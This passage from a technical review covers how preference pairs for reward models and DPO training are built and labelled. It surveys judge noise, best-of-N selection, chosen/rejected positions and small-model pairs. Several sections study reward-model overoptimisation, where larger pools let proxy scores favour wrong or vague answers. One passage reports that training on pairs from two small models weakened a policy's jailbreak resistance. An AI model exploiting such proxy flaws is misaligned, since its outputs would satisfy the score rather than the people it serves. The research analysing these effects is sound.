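RLCD's labels are more accurate in every row, but far below the 98% accuracy that $d = 3$ would give. On harmlessness at 7B, 46% of them are wrong. The policy still became clearly less harmful, which is plausible if the errors are random. Random errors largely cancel, and a 54–46 split among 40,000 pairs leaves about 3,200 more correct labels than wrong ones.

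Random errors in the held-out model pull every measured accuracy towards 50%, which makes the contrast look weaker than it is. If the noisy-checker column is right, the true accuracy on helpfulness at 7B is about 75% rather than 68%. The held-out model can also have consistent biases, which could move the estimate either way. If it scores long answers higher and the positive prompt produces long answers, RLCD's labels will look right more often than they are. Yang and colleagues add that the instructions given to the human labellers may not match the generation prompts. I'd therefore treat the implied separation of 0.66 as only a rough indication of a modest contrast.

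The separations increase with generator size on both tasks, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the weaker helpfulness policy that RLCD produced from 30B data.

A similar calculation with the RLAIF figures for helpfulness implies that the judge's errors are about 5.2 times as large as the real differences in quality at 7B, where the figure is 0.56, and about 1.8 times as large at 30B, where it is 0.66. The calculation has no solution for harmlessness, where the figures are 0.44 and 0.46. Independent errors can lower the figure to 0.50 but not below it, so the judge or the held-out model must be wrong in a consistent direction.

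Current judges are much stronger, but their scores can still be poor at separating answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across the whole dataset its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. Much of that came from agreement about which prompts got good answers in general. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, where the Gaussian model assumes 0.71. Putting 0.27 into the model lowers the accuracy of best-versus-worst pairs to about 67% at $N = 5$ and 82% at $N = 64$. (The reference labels have errors of their own, so the real figures are probably somewhat higher.)

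Part of the problem is the scoring format. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, and two thirds of comparisons were ties. When Landesberg asked it to compare the responses directly in 7,000 pairs, its agreement with the reference rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, counting a tie as half right. About 500 of those pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which inflates both figures. The improvement is still a good reason to select pairs with a pairwise judge, as Pace and colleagues did.

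### When the judge's errors have a cause

The 99.9% figure depends on errors that are independent of everything else about the response. Even then, selection collects a lot of error. The best of 64 responses scores about 3.3 above average in the Gaussian model, and only half of that is real quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula for candidates that a model proposes and a noisy test ranks. Leaving out any error common to all the candidates, the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain by

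$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $h^2$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences, $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. Here $h^2 = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1.41$ and $\kappa_{64} = 2.34$, so the overstatement is about 1.66.

Random error of this kind does little harm to a reward model trained on the pairs, because nothing in the text predicts it. Suppose instead that the judge's error has a cause, such as a bias toward vague answers, and that vagueness varies independently of quality. The labels are still 99.9% right at $N = 64$. But the chosen responses are now 1.66 standard deviations above average in both quality and vagueness, and the rejected ones are equally far below on both. The pairs don't separate the two traits, so a reward model trained on them learns to reward both equally. A larger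 pool doesn't fix this, however accurate the labels are.

Models used to judge responses weigh some features differently than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered responses to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared the preferences of models and people. Reward models' preferences differed from people's most on vagueness and jargon, by more than 50%, and least on structured formatting, by about 15%. For language models acting as judges, the differences were largest on length and vagueness.

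A second judge may not catch these errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with classifier-like models that return only a probability for each permitted verdict. On graded criteria, the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Passing uncertain cases from one kind to the other gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, and even a vendor's more expensive model repeated the cheaper one's errors. Keeping only pairs that several judges agree on would therefore not remove errors they all make.

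### When a larger pool makes the choice worse

In the Gaussian model a larger pool always yields a better best response, just more slowly than the scores suggest. Real selection can go into reverse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when this happens for questions with a checkable answer. Let correct responses have reward-model scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong responses $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. In a small pool the means matter most, so the top response is usually correct if $\mu_c > \mu_w$. In a very large pool the top response comes from whichever group has the wider spread. If that is the wrong responses, the top score starts to belong to a wrong answer at a pool size of roughly

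$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

With means 1 apart and $\sigma_c = 1$, the turning point is at about 260 responses when $\sigma_w = 1.3$ but about 60 when $\sigma_w = 1.35$, so a developer can't expect to guess a safe pool size.

Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Correct responses had the higher mean score, but wrong ones often had the wider spread, so the top-scoring response can be wrong once the pool is large enough. This would be a bigger problem for best-versus-worst pairs than for picking an answer. The lowest-scoring response is already wrong, so past that turning point both responses in the pair are wrong, and the label only records which one the reward model scored higher.

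Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline with answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They also trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Where the prediction is poor, the response is unusual and its score is suspect. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct:

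| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, best pool size | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Highest score, pool of 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Highest score after a penalty for unusual responses, pool of 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Most typical response, pool of 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

In a pool of 512, choosing the most typical response without using the score beat choosing by reward model score on all three benchmarks. The reward model was fairly weak, so the size of the drop may not be normal. Building pairs would also require reversing the penalty when choosing the rejected response, because subtracting it from every score would fill the rejected side with unusual responses.

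Pace and colleagues saw no decline up to 64 summaries, which fits these results because the turning point depends on where the errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a toy example. When the proxy score overrates outputs that are rare and bad, best-of-N selection first raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as the pool grows. When the proxy overrates a common output, the true reward falls from the start. A test on small pools would therefore miss the rare error, though it would catch the common one.

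### The price of clean labels

Every method of raising label accuracy in the Gaussian model works by making the responses more different. The last column below, which again extends the appendix, shows how many close pairs are left:

| How the pair is made | Labels right | Pairs with a true gap of at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples and a judge | 75% | 11% |
| Opposed prompts, $d = 1$ | 76% | 9% |
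| Opposed prompts, $d = 3$ | 98% | 1% |
| Best and worst of 5 | 92% | 5% |
| Best and worst of 64 | 99.9% | about 0.1% |

With $d = 3$, RLCD's opposed prompts give more accurate labels on close pairs, but they produce so few of these pairs that there is less to learn from them in total. Out of 10,000 judged pairs, about 1,125 are close, and the judge gets 63 more of them right than wrong. Out of 10,000 pairs from the opposed prompts, only about 120 are close, and the surplus is 18. At the separations implied by the 2023 measurements, few close pairs were lost. With $d = 0.66$, about 10% of pairs are still close.

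Skipping close pairs is probably worthwhile when the judge is poor. In simulations, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) made the comparisons steadily more ambiguous, and the learned reward led to worse choices on clean test data, with more variation between runs, which supports filtering out doubtful pairs. But close pairs are still useful if a judge can label them. In Landesberg's pairwise test, GPT-5 agreed with the reference on 94.1% of pairs with large gaps and 66.3% of pairs with small ones. His small gaps cover a different range from the 0.2 used here, so the comparison with 52.8% is loose, but skipping close pairs with a judge like that discards real information. Yang and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that developers with a strong enough judge could do the opposite of RLCD and use prompts to push the two responses closer together than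 they would be by chance.

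## Which members of a pool to pair when training with DPO

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, so the choice of which two responses to pair from a pool shapes the policy. Developers usually pair the best response with the worst, as in West-of-N, from a pool of only a few responses scored by a reward model or a judge. Zephyr, a chat model from 2023, was trained on pairs that matched the highest-scoring response with a random one from the rest. Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 method in which a model scores its own responses, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO that needs no reference model, did the same with five samples per prompt.

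Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) still used this recipe in *LLM-jp-4* when training a family of open Japanese models. They sampled four responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored most responses for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and responses to safety prompts from 1 to 5. The developers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses if the highest scored at least 7 and the gap was at least 2. For safety prompts, the thresholds were 4 and 1. They also dropped pairs in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other, to keep the model from learning a length preference. The datasets have about 155,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,000 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

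The floor and the gap exclude prompts that the model always answers well, which give no clearly worse response to reject, and prompts that it always answers badly, which give no response worth imitating. Other researchers have tested whether four samples are enough and whether the lowest-scoring response is the right one to reject.

### Larger pools under the usual recipe

A larger pool should contain a better chosen response and a worse rejected one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried pools of 5 to 200 responses with four models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and base versions of Llama and Mistral that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and the reward model ArmoRM scored the responses. They evaluated the trained policies with AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a policy's answers to 805 questions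 with GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

None of the four models improved steadily. The fine-tuned Llama's scores fluctuated, and Mistral-7B-Instruct's rose slightly before falling. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. With 805 questions, the standard error is up to about 1.8 percentage points, so the rise from 5 to 20 samples may be chance, but the later fall of almost five points is harder to explain that way. All of these policies still scored far higher than the model before DPO training, which scored 23.8%.

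Pace and colleagues had found the opposite for reward models, which kept improving up to 64 responses.

### Seven positions in the distribution of rewards

To find out which response in the pair caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their rewards. They kept seven responses: the highest, the lowest, and the ones closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. These allow 21 pairings in which the chosen response has the higher reward. They trained each of the four models on each pairing, which produced 84 policies.

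Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu - 2\sigma$ worked best in most cases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points above the usual recipe with five samples. Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu + \sigma$ gave only 34.63%. No pairing made a policy worse than it was before DPO.

They then repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples per prompt, again on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the length-controlled win rates:

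| Rejected response | Chosen: highest of 400 | Chosen: $\mu + 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4% | – |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |

When the chosen response is the highest-scoring of the 400, the win rate is nearly the same whether the rejected one is average or two standard deviations below average. It drops sharply only at the two ends of the column.

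At the top end, the two responses are too similar. The highest of 400 normally distributed scores is on average about $3\sigma$ above the mean, so the first row has a margin of roughly $1\sigma$. The training loss for these pairs stopped falling early, and Xiao and colleagues think the model had trouble telling the responses apart.

The drop at the bottom is stranger. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, since pairs of highest and lowest responses reached the lowest training loss of the six sets they tracked but gave a mediocre policy. They also derive that the expected margin between the extremes of a pool of $n$ responses grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, and argue that a margin this large saturates the loss and leaves little to learn. But the derivation uses the reward model's scores where the DPO loss uses the policy's implicit rewards. Every pair starts training with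 the same DPO loss, however far apart its scores are.

Their own figures also count against an explanation based on the margin alone. If the scores are normally distributed, pairing the highest-scoring response with the one at $\mu - 2\sigma$ gives a margin of about $5\sigma$, and so does pairing the one at $\mu + 2\sigma$ with the lowest-scoring response. Yet the win rate is 49.1% for the first pairing and 39.4% for the second. The problem seems to be the lowest-scoring response itself.

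Real scores aren't quite normally distributed. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for deciding how many responses to sample, reports that reward distributions occasionally have a tail of extremely low scores. A response in that tail has probably failed in an obvious way, such as by breaking off or repeating itself. The policy can tell it from a good response by that fault, and then learns little about what makes an ordinary answer better. This would explain the low training loss, but it is a conjecture. A long tail would also make the margin of the second pairing wider than $5\sigma$.

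Xiao and colleagues also tried positions beyond two standard deviations. With pools of 200 and the highest response chosen, rejecting the response nearest $\mu - 3\sigma$ gave 44.1% and rejecting the one nearest $\mu - 4\sigma$ gave 43.6%, close to the 43.1% for rejecting the lowest. These results are weaker evidence than they might seem, because the lowest of 200 normal draws lies at about $-2.7\sigma$ on average, so all three rules pick the same response for many prompts.

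### Best of many against worst of five

Finding a response near $\mu - 2\sigma$ requires a pool large enough to estimate the distribution. Xiao and colleagues therefore propose a simpler rule, in which the chosen response is the highest-scoring of all $n$ and the rejected response is the lowest-scoring of five picked at random. When $n = 5$, this is the usual best-versus-worst selection. Increasing $n$ raises the expected score of the chosen response without changing that of the rejected one.

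They describe the worst of five as an effective proxy for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but the lowest of five normal draws lies on average at $\mu - 1.16\sigma$ and falls below $\mu - 2\sigma$ only about 11% of the time. The rule still works because $\mu - \sigma$ does almost as well as $\mu - 2\sigma$ in the table above.

With this rule, all four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200. Scores also rose and then levelled off with a different reward model from the Skywork series. For a given pool, the rule selects the same chosen response as best-versus-worst, so the earlier decline must come from the choice of rejected response. Yano and colleagues had shown that the top-scored responses in a very large pool can be largely wrong answers that a reward model overrates, but that effect was evidently too weak here to cancel the benefit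 of a larger pool.

The gain is modest for the amount of extra sampling. Going from 5 samples to 200 takes 40 times as much sampling and raises the average chosen response from about $1.2\sigma$ to $2.7\sigma$ above the mean. With 400 samples, Xiao and colleagues reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.1%, which is 3.9 points above their own five-sample DPO policy. But the SimPO paper had already reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five samples, and 53.7% for SimPO. Differences in how the two groups ran DPO therefore changed the win rate by about 3 points, nearly as much as the extra 395 samples did. Without length control, Xiao and colleagues' policy had a higher win rate, 50.2% against 47.5% for both the DPO and SimPO policies in the SimPO paper.

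Pool size also made little difference outside chat. On tests of science questions, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics, policies trained with pools of 5 and 200 responses scored within about a point of each other.

### Varying the chosen and rejected responses separately

Best-versus-worst selection improves the chosen response and worsens the rejected one, so when it works, we can't tell which change helped. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan and colleagues varied one response in the pair at a time. They took 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, and collected five responses to each from existing datasets and Mistral models. A Skywork reward model ranked the five as best, high, medium, low and worst. The researchers then used DPO to train Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. The table shows length-controlled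 win rates on AlpacaEval 2, each averaged over three runs. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7%.

| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best / low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best / medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best / high | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High / worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium / worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low / worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On UltraFeedback, moving the chosen response down three ranks lowered performance by 10.7 points, while moving the rejected response up three ranks lowered it by 2.9. On Open Assistant 2, the drops were 5.7 and 1.3 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen response limits how well DPO can perform, and their theoretical analysis predicts the same.

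They also say that performance shows no steady trend as the rejected response changes. That is fair for Open Assistant 2, but on UltraFeedback, scores for chat, general knowledge (MMLU) and instruction following (IFEval) all fell steadily as the rejected response improved. The effect is small, but it favours using the worst of the five responses as the rejected one.

DPO on Open Assistant 2 lowered the model's IFEval score with every pairing tested. The model scored 74.3 before training and as low as 66.5 after training on the low/worst pairs.

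A second experiment separates the quality of the chosen response from the size of the reward margin. Pan and colleagues built four UltraFeedback datasets with large or small margins and high or low chosen quality. They then made two more by keeping the chosen responses of an existing dataset and swapping the rejected ones:

| Dataset | Average chosen score | Average margin | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
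| Large margin, high quality | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| Same chosen responses, narrower margin | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| Small margin, high quality | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| Same chosen responses, wider margin | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| Large margin, low quality | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Small margin, low quality | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Improving the chosen responses while keeping the margin roughly constant raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the margin with identical chosen responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The changes in reward score weren't equally large, but improving the chosen responses also helped more per point of reward score, adding 2.3 to 4.0 points of win rate compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for widening the margin.

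Pan and colleagues also trained models without stored rejected responses. They compared fine-tuning on the best responses alone with DPO that used the same chosen responses and sampled the rejected ones from the current policy. Fine-tuning reached 35.8% on UltraFeedback and 18.7% on Open Assistant 2, while DPO reached 37.6% and 19.0%. Most of the improvement came from imitating good answers, and adding rejected responses raised the results by less than two points on each dataset.

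### A threshold in place of a fixed pair

An older experiment on Llama-2-7B gave the rejected response a larger role. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from the policy and scored them with a reward model of 6.9 billion parameters. Their method considers all 120 possible pairs and keeps each one whose scores $r_i$ and $r_j$ satisfy

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta$$

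Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, $\tau$ is a temperature and $\eta$ is the threshold. With $\tau = 1$, a threshold of 0.9 requires a gap of at least 2.2. The rule sets a minimum gap but doesn't otherwise favour the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in the pool.

Khaki and colleagues compared this threshold rule with best-versus-worst, best-versus-random, the datasets' original pairs, PPO, and fine-tuning on the best response alone. GPT-4 judged the policies on AlpacaEval and on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. The threshold rule did best, followed by best-versus-worst. Best-versus-random did not improve on the starting model on MT-Bench, which Khaki and colleagues attribute to the random response sometimes being a good one.

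The threshold rule's win may be partly due to more training data, since it can draw many pairs from one prompt, whereas the other DPO variants get one each. Comparing best-versus-worst with the original pairs is fairer because both had the same number of pairs. Best-versus-worst won, even with a reward model trained only on the original pairs. Because the labels added no new human judgement, Khaki and colleagues attribute the win to the policy having written both responses itself.

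Pan and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that best-versus-worst and best-versus-random perform similarly, but Khaki and colleagues themselves reported that best-versus-worst was consistently better. Both accounts could be true if the difference was small.

*Ada-RS* (2026) uses a related idea to teach a model when extended reasoning is worthwhile. It samples equal numbers of responses with and without reasoning, scores them, and uses rejection sampling to decide which candidate pairs to use for DPO. It also adds a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

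### How far the findings conflict

Xiao and colleagues call the position of the rejected response crucial, while Pan and colleagues find that it has little effect. Much of this disagreement comes from the range of responses each group considered. Pan and colleagues used pools of five, where the lowest response is usually an ordinary weak answer. Xiao and colleagues found that taking the rejected response from the bottom of the pool did damage in pools of 200 and 400. When they paired the highest response with a rejected response between $\mu - 2\sigma$ and $\mu$, Xiao and colleagues' win rates also stayed within a point of each other, as Pan and colleagues would predict.

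The small-margin results are also compatible. Xiao and colleagues paired responses at $\mu + 2\sigma$ and $\mu + \sigma$, which were nearly interchangeable. Pan and colleagues never paired responses that similar, and their narrowest average margin was 1.34 points of reward score. A random rejected response, as in Zephyr, is usually, but not always, far enough from the best one. In a pool of 16 normally distributed scores, about one in ten of the responses left after removing the best still lies more than $1\sigma$ above the mean.

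Two conditions, a good chosen response and a minimum margin, therefore explain most of the evidence: Pan and colleagues' experiments, the weakness of best-versus-random in 2024, and all but the last row of Xiao and colleagues' table. They don't explain why using the lowest response in a large pool does harm even when both conditions hold. Preventing that harm takes either a further rule against very unusual rejected responses or a small pool. LLM-jp-4's developers had a quality floor and a minimum gap, and because they drew four samples, their lowest response is on average only about $1\sigma$ below the mean.

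How much more the chosen response matters than the rejected one probably depends on whether the policy wrote the responses. Pan and colleagues' best responses came from other sources and could be much better than what the policy would have written, so copying them taught the policy something new. When Khaki and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on the best of its own 16 responses, the result was poor. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, where every response also came from the policy, moving the rejected response from $\mu$ to $\mu + \sigma$ lowered performance by 6 points, more than the 3.9 points gained by going from five samples to 400. A team that samples from its own policy has more reason to worry about the choice of rejected response than Pan and colleagues' figures suggest.

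The training settings also differed. Xiao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ for three of their four models, while LLM-jp-4 used 0.5. A small $\beta$ constrains the model less, which may make a badly chosen rejected response more harmful. Neither study varied $\beta$ and the pairing rule together.

### How many samples, and for which prompts

If the main benefit of a larger pool is a better chosen response, the gain from each added sample shrinks quickly. When scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a sixth sample raises the expected maximum by about $0.10\sigma$ and a twenty-first by about $0.02\sigma$. The gain is also smaller for prompts that the policy answers in much the same way every time, because their $\sigma$ is small.

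BEACON uses the rewards seen so far to decide whether to stop sampling early. It draws three responses, estimates the mean and spread of the rewards, and updates both estimates after each further draw. It aims to maximise the expected value of $z_K - Kc$, where $z_K$ is the best reward after $K$ draws and $c$ is a penalty per draw that the developer sets. It stops sampling once the expected gain from continuing is no greater than $c$. Extremely low scores would inflate the estimated spread and make further draws look more promising than they are, so BEACON replaces each with the current mean.

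On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B got 55.2% right when a reward model picked the best of 32 samples and 54.0% when BEACON stopped sampling early, after 6.5 samples on average. In what they call a preliminary experiment, Wan and colleagues also used BEACON to generate pairs for seven rounds of DPO on the same model. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was comparable to that with 16 samples for every prompt, and the number of samples fell from round to round as the policy became more consistent. BEACON's stopping rule considers only the best response, so it can stop before it has found a suitable one to reject. If it stops early because the rewards barely differ, a minimum margin between rewards would tend to exclude that prompt.

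The saving can be larger if a developer skips whole prompts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, object to selecting pairs by reward margin because the margin contains no information about the policy. A pair can have a wide margin and teach nothing if the policy already prefers the right response. Their method, DOTA, scores a pair with chosen response $y_+$ and rejected response $y_-$ by what they call preference perplexity:

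$$\mathrm{PFP} = \log \pi_\theta(y_- \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)$$

The score is high when the policy finds the rejected response more probable than the chosen one. Computing it requires the responses, which are the expensive part, so DOTA groups similar prompts and generates pairs for a few from each group. It then samples mostly from groups with high scores, but gives some preference to groups it has rarely tried. In each of three rounds of DPO, it generates pairs for 30% of the prompts. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over nine benchmarks with fixed answers and four open-ended ones:

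| Pairs used in each round | Fixed answers | Open-ended | Computation (EFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 39.3 | 57.2 | 5.8 |
| 30% with the widest margins (Less-is-More) | 41.6 | 60.0 | 11.3 |
| 30% selected by DOTA | 42.8 | 61.9 | 6.0 |
| All | 42.4 | 62.0 | 19.8 |

DOTA matched the results of training on every prompt with less than a third of the computation. Less-is-More, which combines the reward model's margin with the policy's implicit reward margin, also clearly beat random selection. Margins are therefore useful for choosing pairs, even if difficulty is a better guide. Less-is-More used more computation than DOTA because it must generate every pair before choosing among them.

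The theory behind DOTA is weaker than its results. Zhang and colleagues argue that a high preference perplexity implies a large gradient and so a large update. But they derive only that the gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to the gradient of the log ratio, and a quantity can be large while its gradient is small. The DPO loss is also the same for every pair at the start of each round, whatever the pair's preference perplexity.

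The score also has two practical drawbacks. When the reward model labels a pair the wrong way round, the policy may well assign a higher probability to the response marked as rejected, so selecting for difficulty also selects for label noise. Zhang and colleagues limit this risk by using a strong reward model from the Skywork series, but the risk would be greater with a weaker judge. The score also rises when the chosen response is the longer of the two, because a long response has a lower total log probability than a short one. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave out length normalisation because, they argue, preferences apply to whole responses. If a developer combined DOTA with LLM-jp-4's recipe, the recipe's length limit would remove some of the pairs DOTA ranks highest.

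## Pairs from unequal models and from edited responses

Choosing a pair from a pool requires a reward model or a judge to score every response. Developers can skip the scoring if they know in advance which response should be better. They can take the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, or have a model improve an existing response and mark the improved version as chosen. As in RLCD, each label is based on how the responses were produced, so it is wrong whenever the weaker model answers better or the edit makes the response worse.

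### Ranking by model size, examples and prompt

Labelling by model strength dates from the same year as RLCD, when *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim and colleagues, 2023) presented ALMoST. This method generates responses using several prompts and models of several sizes. According to the survey *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), ALMoST assumes that larger models with more and better examples in the prompt tend to answer better. It ranks the responses accordingly and trains a reward model on the comparisons.

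Kim and colleagues tested each part of this assumption by having GPT-4 compare their generators with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. The win rate rose with every increase in model size, while adding examples helped only a little. The quality of the examples mattered most. LLaMA-7B with three examples from a carefully designed prompt did better than LLaMA-30B with five from an ordinary one. Model size can therefore be safely used to label the better response only if both models get the same prompt.

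### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that a policy can improve by training on pairs whose chosen responses are no better than its own, provided the chosen responses are better than the rejected ones in some informative way. The "delta" is this gap in quality. Fine-tuning on the same chosen responses alone would not help, and might do harm.

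Their simplest experiment treats the number of bold section headings in a response as its quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average before training:

| Training | Headings in the training responses | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 chosen, 2 rejected | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 chosen, 3 rejected | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 chosen, 3 rejected | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the policy towards using three headings. DPO trained it to favour more headings, and it ended up turning nearly every word into one. A preference pair shows which way to change a response but not how far, which is useful for mathematical accuracy but harmful for almost any matter of style.

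Geng and colleagues then tested whether the method could improve general quality. They paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses with those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and trained the larger model to prefer its own. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning the model on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain of 0.4 is small, but the drop after reversing the labels suggests that the gain came from training the model to prefer the larger model's responses over the smaller one's.

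### Two small models in place of a judge

The main experiment simplifies the training of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Its original developers collected responses from strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and about 265,000 of the same prompts. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one, with no judge. They also tried two other pairs of small models. The upper rows give the scores of the models that wrote the chosen responses, and the lower rows those of the policy:

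| Model | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 41.6 | 66.2 | 44.2 | 7.2 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 18.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.1 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 17.8 | 57.5 |
| Policy before DPO | 31.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Policy, Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 39.9 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Policy, Llama 3B over 1B | 40.9 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
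| Policy, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 42.6 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Policy, original Tülu 3 pairs | 42.6 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

The pairs from the small models matched the original ones. However, Qwen 2.5 3B is weak only on average. It scores twice as high as the untrained policy on MATH, so the gain there is not evidence that the policy can improve beyond its teacher. Pairs that prefer Qwen 1.5B's responses to Qwen 0.5B's provide better evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both models were clearly worse than the policy, but training on their responses still raised its accuracy from 76.0% to 79.8%.

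Geng and colleagues also fine-tuned the policy on responses from Qwen models of different sizes. This helped only when the Qwen model was stronger than the policy. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model improved the policy more than fine-tuning on responses from the 72B model did. However, the policy had already been fine-tuned on human and GPT-4o responses, so it may have had little to gain from more fine-tuning.

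GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels that preferred Qwen 3B's response to Qwen 1.5B's. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9, so the labels it disagreed with did no visible harm. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked size-based labels against known answers. Among pairs that exact matching could tell apart, the labels were right for 84.5% to 89.1% on agentic tasks but only about 66% on reasoning tasks. Exact matching could tell apart at most 24% of all pairs, usually because both responses in the other pairs were wrong.

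A larger model can also be worse in some respects. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, and training on response pairs from these two models lowered the policy's average resistance to jailbreaks from 90.1% to 74.7%.

To see how wide the gap should be, Geng and colleagues trained the policy on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4o scored each model's responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the policy worse. The probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was unlearning good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

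### Why a weak pair can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. The inputs $x$ are random Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions, and a direction $\theta^*$ determines each input's true label, 0 or 1. A model is another direction $\theta$, and its accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. Two teachers label each input, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher $\theta_c$'s label $y_c$ to the worse teacher $\theta_r$'s label $y_r$. The loss is $-\big(\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)$.

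Where the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. Where they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's label. Averaged over all inputs, the update is proportional to

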